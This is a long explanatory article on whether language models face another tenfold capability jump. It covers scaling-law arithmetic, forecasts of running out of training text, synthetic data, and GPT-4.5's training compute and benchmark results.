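# Whether large language models are near another tenfold jump in capability, and what the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 shows

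## What a tenfold jump means and how language models improve

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. For years developers improved them mainly by training bigger networks on more text with more computation. Since 2024 they have also let the models compute for longer before answering. Observers disagree about whether these methods are close to producing another large jump in capability or are starting to yield smaller gains.

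Those who see a slowdown point out that the supply of public text is finite, and that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, struck many users as a modest step. Others argue that better algorithms and more computation when answering have kept progress on trend, and that a further jump is close or has already begun. By November 2026 the two sides were drawing opposite conclusions from new data. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took a study of the AI company Anthropic as a sign that progress was speeding up, without strong diminishing returns. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI show far less ability than the popular charts imply. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it comes from "tenfold jump" and "diminishing returns" each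 having more than one meaning.

### From raw text to a working model

Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of one. The network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and its adjustable numbers are called parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, which start out random.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The developer runs a very large body of text through the network, which at each position outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program checks which token actually came next, takes the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make this number smaller. The average of this number over many tokens is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions. For a single token, the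 number is 0.69 if the network gave the correct token a probability of one half and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one hundredth.

The result is the base model, which only continues text. If a user types in a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training covers all the changes the developer makes to the parameters after that. It includes training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the parameters to make whatever led to success more likely. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises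 reporting by MIT Technology Review.

A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but the amount of computation it uses on a question can vary. It can write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before it replies, or make many attempts in parallel. The computation used to answer a question is called test-time compute. The developer pays for it with every answer, whereas pretraining is a one-time expense.

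Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. There is a handy approximation for it:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the factor of 6 covers a forward pass, which computes the prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations to train.

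### A formula for the loss

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget of compute. Should it go into a bigger network or into more text? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining. E, called the irreducible loss, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^a is the loss added because the network has only N parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added because it trained on only D tokens. Together, these two terms are called the reducible loss. A and B set their size, and a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants (E, A, B, a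 and b) come from fitting a curve to experiments rather than from theory.

The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours in a figure in the original paper, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The original team had averaged the formula's errors instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. One of the team's lead authors later confirmed this. The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

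With these one can work out what ten times the compute buys. The best split of a budget is the one where moving a little compute from parameters to tokens, or back, no longer helps. At that point aA/N^a equals bB/D^b, and both penalties then fall in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)). With the refitted exponents, ab/(a+b) is 0.178. Ten to the power of −0.178 is 0.66, so each tenfold rise in compute leaves 66 percent of the reducible loss and removes about a third. Starting from the model with 70 billion parameters, the arithmetic goes like this:

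| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 10 times that | 228 billion | 4.3 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 | 14.6% |
| 100 times | 742 billion | 13 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 | 15.2% |
| 1,000 times | 2.4 trillion | 41 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 | 15.5% |

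(The last column is the geometric mean. Its ceiling, with the reducible loss at zero, is 16.2 percent.)

The estimate of a third is fairly robust, since the original constants give a cut of 30 percent instead of 34. The value of E is less certain. Its standard error is 0.03, a fifth of the reducible loss in the first row, and the original fit put E at 1.69. The lower rows also extrapolate the formula far beyond the models used to fit it. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, saw signs of curvature at high compute, and never trained on the same text twice.

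Parameters and tokens grow at nearly the same rate down the table, each by a little over three times for every tenfold rise in compute. This was the paper's main finding. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which started this line of work, Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of a tenfold rise in compute on size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues arrived at about 20 tokens per parameter and tested this ratio with Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the first row. Chinchilla used the same compute as the earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text, and did better on nearly every test. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues also gives a ratio of about 20, whereas the faulty constants had implied about 70.

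The ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for what the model costs to run afterwards, a limit that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A developer who expects millions of users may prefer a small model trained on far more tokens than the ratio suggests. Meta trained its LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,875 per parameter. With either approach, developers need more text as compute grows, which is why people worry about running out of it.

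### Two meanings of diminishing returns

The table shows severely diminishing returns. The first tenfold rise in compute lowers the loss by 0.053, the next by 0.035 and the one after by 0.023. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute, and cutting it to a tenth would take about 400,000 times. Published charts tend to hide this because they put both axes on a logarithmic scale, where a power law is a straight line. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* calls the effect deceptive, because the loss seems to fall steadily with no diminishing returns.

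In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner argued in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* that AI progress was slowing. He wrote that someone who had absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not know ten times as much economics after reading a hundred more. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied in the comments that this was true and that everyone in the field had known it in detail. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," Gwern wrote, and developers had used the power laws that describe this pattern to plan their models. Only a result worse than the power law predicts would be news, and in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* Gwern proposes using the phrase "diminishing returns" only for that case.

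If a developer spends ten times the compute and the reducible loss falls by a third, returns are diminishing as the scaling law predicts. If the loss falls by only a tenth, the run may have been faulty, the extra text may have been poor, or the law may have stopped holding at that scale. Kaplan and colleagues expected their equations to stop holding eventually, because two of them contradicted each other at scales far beyond the models they had tested.

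Gwern's comment also lists several failures that a disappointed user could not tell apart. Training might break down partway, or it might run normally but produce a model that predicts text less well than it should. The developer might have scaled up less than people assumed. The model might predict text as well as planned but do no better on tests of reasoning, or do better on the tests without users finding it more useful. Only some of these failures would be evidence against the scaling law.

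### Two measures of what models can do

Loss alone is a poor guide to usefulness. Models with the same loss tend to perform similarly, but their performance can still differ, and the formula doesn't predict the loss at which a particular skill will appear. Arguments about jumps therefore rely mainly on two measures of performance.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to 30 hours. The model has to identify which of four files is a shell script in a three-second task, fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation in a nine-minute task, and make a trading program run 30 times faster in an eight-hour task. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful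 times as the task's length; researchers estimated the length of the rest. Each model attempts every task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

Longer tasks fail more often, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to each model's results. In a form equivalent to the one that METR (2026) gives in a note on its modelling assumptions, it is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

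Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β is how steeply p falls as t increases. The 50 percent time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. An imaginary model with h at two hours and β at 1 would have an 80 percent chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80 percent horizon would therefore be half an hour, a quarter of its 50 percent horizon.

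*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, explains that a two-hour horizon measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model can work unattended. That person is closer to a new hire than to someone who already knows the project, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work. METR estimates that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's value, because a suite that happens to be easy or hard shifts every model the same way. METR also warned in 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few long tasks. According to Newsroom America, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues addressed this in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by using much longer and more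 open-ended tasks.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It tackles a different nuisance. Benchmarks, the standard tests for models, go stale within months as scores approach 100 percent, and two models have often not taken the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, stitched 38 benchmarks together using the scores of 179 models. Their method again rests on a logistic curve:

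expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − δ)))

θ is the model's capability, δ the benchmark's difficulty and s its slope, meaning how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The fitting program looks for the set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces all the scores at once. Both METR and Epoch AI are borrowing here from item response theory, which testing agencies use to compare students who sat different exams. The difference is in where difficulty comes from. METR takes it from a stopwatch, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) observes in treating human time as a covariate, while Epoch AI infers it from the pattern of scores.

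Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from an expected score of 20 percent to 80 percent, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. The point scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two.

A single number cannot capture everything a model is good at. Ho and colleagues assume for simplicity that it can, and say that this assumption is false. A specialised model can score low while being excellent in its own field, and a developer can inflate a model's score by training it towards particular benchmarks.

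### Four readings of an order-of-magnitude jump

In its plainest sense, a tenfold jump means ten times the training compute, which is a claim about spending. Under the refitted scaling law, that increase cuts the reducible loss by a third. In the same Econlib comment, Gwern put the leaps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at a hundredfold or more, and thought the gains from a tenfold step might well be subtle and disappointing.

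A tenfold jump may instead mean ten times the effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since some reference date. If new methods reach the same capability with a quarter of the compute, a run with 2.5 times as much compute counts as a tenfold step. This measure is closer to what developers care about, but it is harder to verify. Anyone can calculate the training compute if the developer publishes the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D. Estimating the gain from methods requires comparing old and new models, and the result depends on which skills are tested, since post-training that greatly improves mathematics may do little for other skills.

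A third meaning of a tenfold jump is a tenfold increase in some output, most often task length, so that models that handled one-hour tasks now handle ten-hour ones. This can happen without any departure from the trend, since a time horizon that doubles every six months grows tenfold in about 20 months. A tenfold comparison also needs a scale with a true zero, which hours have and the ECI lacks, so "ten times the ECI" is meaningless. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation still holds, a tenfold increase in task length would correspond to about 17 points.

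On the most demanding reading, a tenfold jump means that capability starts rising faster than its existing trend and keeps doing so, whatever the multiple. Ho and colleagues designed their framework partly to detect such accelerations. Its arbitrary scale doesn't matter for this purpose, because a change of slope shows up in any units. But one strong model is weak evidence of an acceleration, because releases scatter around any trend line, and the answer can depend on which year the line starts from. A test suite can also miss a real acceleration, because once the best models pass nearly every task, it can't measure how much better they have become.

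## The forecast that public text would run out

Under the Chinchilla rule, every tenfold rise in compute requires about three times as much text, but the supply of human-written text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) at Epoch AI predicted that training runs would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. People who expect progress in language models to level off often cite these dates.

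### Counting the text on the web

For the revised estimate, Villalobos and colleagues put Google's index at 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. Using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, they found that an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or about 1,750 tokens at roughly 4 bytes each. Multiplying by the number of pages gives about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that draws each quantity from its whole range gives a median of 510 trillion, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty in the page count.

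As a check, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much people write. From the big platforms' usage figures, they estimated that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They scaled this by the number of internet users in each year and added up the years to get about 3,100 trillion tokens. They treat this total as an upper bound because it includes text that search engines can't reach.

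The raw count needs two corrections. Much web text is junk or duplication, and they concluded from filtering experiments that developers can use only 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without hurting performance. But a model can keep learning from the same text over several readings, so they multiply the stock by 3 to 5. With the middle of each range, the 510 trillion tokens shrink to about 100 trillion tokens of distinct, decent text. Reading that text about four times gives about 400 trillion, which matches their headline figure for the "effective stock".

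These corrections also explain most of the change from the first version. In 2022 the team had assumed that good text meant curated material, such as books and scientific papers, plus the better parts of the web, about 10 trillion tokens in all. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections, and others showed that repeating text a few times does little harm. The projected limit moved several years later because researchers had learned to use more of the existing text. That might happen again, in which case the new dates would also be too early.

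### When demand meets supply

To estimate demand, Villalobos and colleagues examined about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 and found that training sets had grown about 2.4 times a year. The largest sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, they would grow fortyfold and reach the stock of 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years, in 2028. The stock grows by 0 to 10 percent a year, too slowly to make much difference.

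They also projected demand from compute. With 20 training tokens (D) for each parameter (N), the formula C ≈ 6ND becomes:

C ≈ 0.3 D², or D ≈ √(C/0.3)

The text that a compute-optimal run needs therefore grows with the square root of its compute:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 0.6 trillion | 13 trillion |
| 5 × 10^26 | 2 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 5 × 10^27 | 6 trillion | 130 trillion |
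| 5 × 10^28 | 20 trillion | 410 trillion |

Villalobos and colleagues place GPT-4 roughly at the first row. A run ten times larger would fit comfortably within the distinct text. The run in the third row would require some repetition, and the one in the fourth would use up the whole effective stock. The forecast gives equal weight to the historical trend and this compute-based projection. The two agree closely until about 2030, after which limits on money, chips and electricity slow the compute-based projection.

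The amount of usable text is much more uncertain than the date it runs out. If the three ranges (raw text, usable share and repetition) are independent, combining them gives an effective stock of roughly 80 trillion to 2,000 trillion tokens, a factor of five either way. Because demand grows 2.4 times a year, a factor of five moves the date by less than two years. But training compute grows with the square of the amount of text, so the limit could be anywhere from 2 × 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP. Even if the 2028 median is right, it is very uncertain how large a model developers can train before then. The date also assumes that training sets keep growing at the old rate.

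All of this also assumes compute-optimal training, but developers often train small models on extra text, which brings the limit nearer. LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters, for example, used 15 trillion tokens and about 7 × 10^23 FLOP in training. A compute-optimal model trained on the same number of tokens would have had 750 billion parameters and used over 90 times the compute.

Frontier models are overtrained less, because overtraining a very large model takes too much compute. Villalobos and colleagues consider five times the usual ratio reasonable, or 100 tokens per parameter. With the same compute, such a run uses about 2.2 (√5) times as much text. They estimate that training would then reach the limit a year earlier, with a run of about 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

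By late 2026 the period in which text was forecast to run out had begun, but outsiders couldn't tell how close the limit was. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish dataset sizes for their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Among companies that did publish figures, Meta reported 15 trillion training tokens for LLaMA-3 in April 2024, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models a year later, 2.4 times as many. Two models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend, but if growth had continued at that rate, a training run in spring 2026 would have used almost 90 trillion tokens, close to the central estimate for all the distinct usable text. Alibaba's total also includes trillions of tokens written by its earlier models, so it overstates how much human text the company had used.

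### The argument that progress will flatten

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, gave the argument its best-known form. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he argued that compute keeps growing while data doesn't, because there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI, said that the field had reached "peak data", and predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an age of research from 2012 to 2020 had been followed by an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and that the field was now returning to an "age of research", this time with big computers. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

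Sutskever knows as much about pretraining as anyone, but he gave no token count, so others cannot check whether the peak had passed. He also runs a company with far less compute than OpenAI or Google, so he has a stake in the view that ideas now matter more than scale. His prediction about pretraining also fits poorly with the further pretraining gains that OpenAI reported in 2026. In the talk he named agents, synthetic data and compute used while answering as possible successors to pretraining, and he did not claim that AI would stop improving.

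The report of 10 November 2026 from AI100, a Stanford project that has a panel of experts assess the field every five years, takes a similar position. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel of 12, chaired by the Oxford professor Michael Wooldridge, credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years. The panel now thinks that new, high-quality data is running short and that the compute for frontier models has become too expensive. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

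The headline's phrase "running out of road" suggests a gloomier report than the panel's 12 takeaways do, which Smith (2026) lists in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*. The first is that data and compute constraints are shifting the frontier towards reasoning and computation at answering time. The last is that if the current pace holds, the next five years should surprise people as much as the previous five did. The panel evidently thinks one method can run into trouble without the field slowing down. Its first takeaway is an expert judgment with no date or token count, so it supports the worry about data but adds no new measurement.

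A shortage of text would flatten progress only if pretraining on human text remained the main source of improvement and nothing else were good enough to replace the missing text. Villalobos and colleagues doubt the second condition, concluding that better data efficiency, synthetic data and learning from other kinds of data will probably let developers get past the shortage.

Even if nothing replaced public text, scaling would still reduce the loss after the limit was reached. The loss formula gives a rough estimate of how much. With 20 trillion parameters and 400 trillion tokens, the refitted constants give a reducible loss of about 0.021, a little over half of it due to the limited number of parameters. If the text stopped growing there and the developer used all additional compute for a bigger network, the next tenfold rise in compute would remove 30 percent of the reducible loss, compared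 with 34 percent if text were unlimited. The second tenfold rise would remove 19 percent of what remained, and the third 11 percent.

These figures are probably too generous, since they come from extrapolating the formula a very long way and counting repeated text as new. But they suggest that a shortage of text would weaken scaling over several tenfold steps, each extremely expensive.

### Reading the same text again

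The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text more than once. One full pass through a dataset is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, to find out how quickly repetition loses its value. They fitted this formula:

D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

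U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The fitted constant R* is about 15. With four epochs, R is 3 and D′ is 3.7 times U, so the four passes are 93 percent as useful as the same amount of fresh text. Sixteen passes are only about two thirds as useful. D′ never exceeds about 16 times U, however many times the model reads the text.

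Villalobos and colleagues had already included this result in their forecast, though people sometimes cite it as an answer to the forecast. It is the source of the factor of 3 to 5 in their effective stock, which they capped at 5 because higher values require a great many inefficient passes. A developer who trains on all the text four times therefore gains no time beyond what the forecast already assumes. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that surplus parameters lose their value faster than repeated tokens, which is another reason to think the figures for a bigger network on fixed text are optimistic.

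Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens. More passes over the text and more parameters helped at first, but eventually the models overfitted, learning the training text so closely that they got worse at predicting new text.

Part of the remedy was stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls the parameters towards zero during training and discourages memorising. The best setting was 30 times the standard one, and with it the loss kept falling as the models grew. The team then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. This lowered the loss further than enlarging a single model could. Taken to the limit, the full recipe matched the baseline with 5.17 times less text. An ensemble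 takes a lot of compute to run, so the team trained a single model to imitate it. That model was eight times smaller and kept 83 percent of the benefit.

This gain comes on top of ordinary repetition, because the baseline already used multiple passes. If it held at the frontier, 400 trillion tokens would be as useful as about 2,000 trillion. That would delay the limit by a little under two years at the old growth rate, or allow roughly 25 times more compute before text ran short. This is far from certain, because the distinct web text in the forecast is about half a million times larger than the dataset in these experiments. The team predicts from fitted curves that the gain will persist, but nobody has published a test anywhere near that scale. The method also uses much more compute per token, so it makes sense only for developers whose compute has outgrown their text, which is the situation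 the forecast describes.

Other sources of data wouldn't delay the limit for long, because demand more than doubles every year. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens that the public can't see. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding all of it would delay the limit by about a year and a half. They doubt developers will use it all, because using private messages would violate people's privacy and several rival companies control the text. Images and video are equivalent to about 1,650 trillion tokens, which they also consider too little to prevent a bottleneck.

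Steady improvements in method would help more. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5 times, with a wide interval from 0.1 to 0.8. In their projection, demand for text grows by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. The improvements would roughly offset that growth if they all came from needing less text, but nobody knows how much comes from that and how much from needing less arithmetic per token. If most of the savings are in arithmetic, the stock of text runs out nearly as soon as forecast.

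### Text written by models

Language models can produce as much text as anyone wants, but that text is only useful for training if another model can learn from it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024. That is about 36 trillion words a year, not far from their estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl.

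Shumailov and colleagues (2024) reported a discouraging result in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a replacement dataset. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated this for several generations. The text got steadily worse, until a prompt about medieval architecture produced a passage about jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this model collapse. Each model is trained on only a finite sample of what the last one could write, so rare words and facts drop out, and later models can't recover them. Each model also adds errors of its own.

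Shumailov and colleagues discarded the human text at each generation, which no sensible developer would do. When they kept a random tenth of the original data, the damage was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of language models on short stories, either replacing the old data at every generation or adding the newly generated text to it. Replacing the data raised the loss over the generations, while adding to it prevented the deterioration.

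They also proved the result for linear regression, a much simpler model. If each generation's data replaces the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the second generation adds a quarter of the original error, the third a ninth, and the fourth a sixteenth, so the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original error.

So model collapse is a weak reason to expect synthetic text to ruin future models, as long as developers keep their old archives, which they have every reason to do. The concern does apply to new text from the web. Stanford HAI cites research by the marketing firm Graphite suggesting that AI has generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. If that's right, the supply of fresh human text is growing more slowly than the web. But Villalobos and colleagues had allowed for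 growth of at most 10 percent a year, so losing all of that growth would hardly change the dates they forecast.

Even if models trained on synthetic text avoid collapse, that text may still not be an adequate substitute for the missing human text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports results from over 1,000 models trained on different mixtures. At the larger data budgets, training on one-third model-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than training on ordinary web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than ordinary web text. Textbook-style material written from scratch by a model did worse than ordinary text in many subjects when used alone.

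Stanford HAI cites this speed-up in the AI Index, but adds that such mixtures do not surpass real data in final model performance. If a mixture gets a model to the same performance sooner, it saves compute and lets a developer get more from the same text. To push back the limit permanently, synthetic text would have to improve the model beyond what human text could. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully make up for the loss of real data in pretraining. Training on synthetic text alone has worked for small models and narrow tasks, but the gains have not carried over to large general-purpose models.

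Moonshot AI's production model Kimi K2 (2025) offers a more encouraging, though narrow, result. Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens and rewrote its best text to get more out of it. An early version scored 23.8 percent on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, after training on the same factual passages ten times, and 28.9 percent after training once on each of ten different rewrites. Because the rewrites added no new facts, this suggests that training on rewrites works better than repeating the same text. Rewriting may therefore raise the factor of 3 to 5 in the forecast, though by how much is unknown.

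Synthetic text can add new information when a program checks it. A model can attempt a million mathematics problems, and a checker can keep only the correct solutions. Those solutions show which of the model's ideas work, which the original text did not. Villalobos and colleagues point to AlphaGeometry, a system that learned to solve olympiad geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. They found the prospects less clear for ordinary prose, where no program can confirm that an essay is insightful or a biography accurate. Stanford HAI likewise finds the recent evidence for synthetic data stronger in post-training, including reinforcement learning, than in pretraining. If human text runs short, models have the best chance of continuing to improve at mathematics and programming, and the shortage would first affect subjects without a reliable checker.

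## GPT-4.5, a larger model that gained less than hoped

The first reports that bigger training runs were disappointing the companies behind them came in November 2024. The Information, a technology news site, wrote about a model that OpenAI called Orion internally and had expected to be significantly better than GPT-4. According to the passage quoted in Newport's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Orion beat earlier models, but the gain in quality was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Futurism's *The AGI bubble is bursting a little bit*, citing the same reporting, adds that some OpenAI researchers saw no improvement in areas such as coding.

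Bloomberg followed within days with an article, republished by TechCentral, in which two people said Orion had finished a first round of training in September and fallen short of the performance OpenAI wanted. It did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training data, partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it on. People at the company did not consider it as big a step as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. An upcoming version of Google's Gemini was also not meeting internal expectations, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus did better than its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost warranted.

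All of these sources were anonymous, and none gave a number. Still, reports of disappointment at three companies at once make a fault in one company's training run a less likely explanation. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that week that scaling laws were only empirical regularities, and that he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain.

### The release

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a giant, expensive model" (Axios, *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind*, 2025). Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens (Willison, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, 2025). GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time, cost $2.50 and $10, so GPT-4.5 was 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times as expensive for output.

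OpenAI warned in its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), that it might not keep offering the model to developers. According to AI Stats, a website that catalogues models, support ended on 14 July 2025, less than five months after the release.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had no such training.

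| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| MMMU | Questions with images | 69.1% | 74.4% | – |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Freelance programming jobs | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
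| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row, but the margins varied widely. It made 38 percent fewer errors than GPT-4o on GPQA but only about 10 percent fewer on SWE-bench Verified. The gain was also large on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where accuracy rose from 38.2 to 62.5 percent. This pattern fits Bloomberg's account that the model had plenty of general text to learn from but not enough code.

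Human testers noticed less of a difference, preferring GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57 to 63 percent of queries, depending on the type. GPT-4.5 cost at least 15 times as much. In the system card, a safety report released with the model, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and did worse than OpenAI's reasoning models on most tests of dangerous capabilities. METR tested an early version and estimated its 50 percent time horizon at around 30 minutes. On METR's tasks, it performed between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

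### How much more compute it used

GPT-4.5 is usually said to have used ten times GPT-4's training compute, but OpenAI gave no figure at the release. OpenAI ended its announcement by saying that every order of magnitude of compute brings new abilities, which suggests a tenfold increase but doesn't state one. The phrase "more than 10x" in the system card refers to an improvement in computational efficiency over GPT-4, not to the amount of compute used in training.

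Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, came closest to a statement in an interview, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025). He said that GPT-4.5 lay "at that next order of magnitude". But when he explained the model's name, he counted both extra compute and better efficiency towards an order of magnitude. On that reading, effective compute rose tenfold and raw compute rose by less.

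Outside estimates mostly agree that GPT-4.5 used ten times the training compute of GPT-4, but they rest on little evidence. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, gave that figure in a comment reproduced by Willison. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by lennxa in *GPT-4.5*, reached it by assuming five times the parameters and twice the text, and said that no released numbers supported it. The experts cited by Fortune (2025) guessed that GPT-4.5 had 4 to 5 trillion parameters, against perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That is less than three times as many, so a tenfold increase in compute would have needed about four times the text, rather than the doubling Lambert assumed.

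GPT-4.5's cost gives a rough check on its training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives $200 million as an illustrative cost for pretraining and, in a footnote, a guess of slightly under $500 million. If an H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, rents for $2 an hour and delivers 40 percent of its peak of about 10^15 operations a second, those sums buy about 1.4 × 10^26 and 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 7 to 18 times GPT-4's compute if GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the figures in Forethought's essay, or 3 to 7 times if it took 5 × 10^25, the figure Villalobos and colleagues used. A tenfold increase is a reasonable guess, but nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out a fivefold one.

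### Whether it fell short of the scaling law

A disappointing model is evidence against the scaling law only if its loss was higher than the law predicted. Chen denied that this had happened. He told Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 performed as OpenAI had projected from all its earlier models, and that "we are seeing the same returns." He had a strong incentive to say so on release day, and outsiders couldn't check his claim because the announcement didn't include GPT-4.5's loss.

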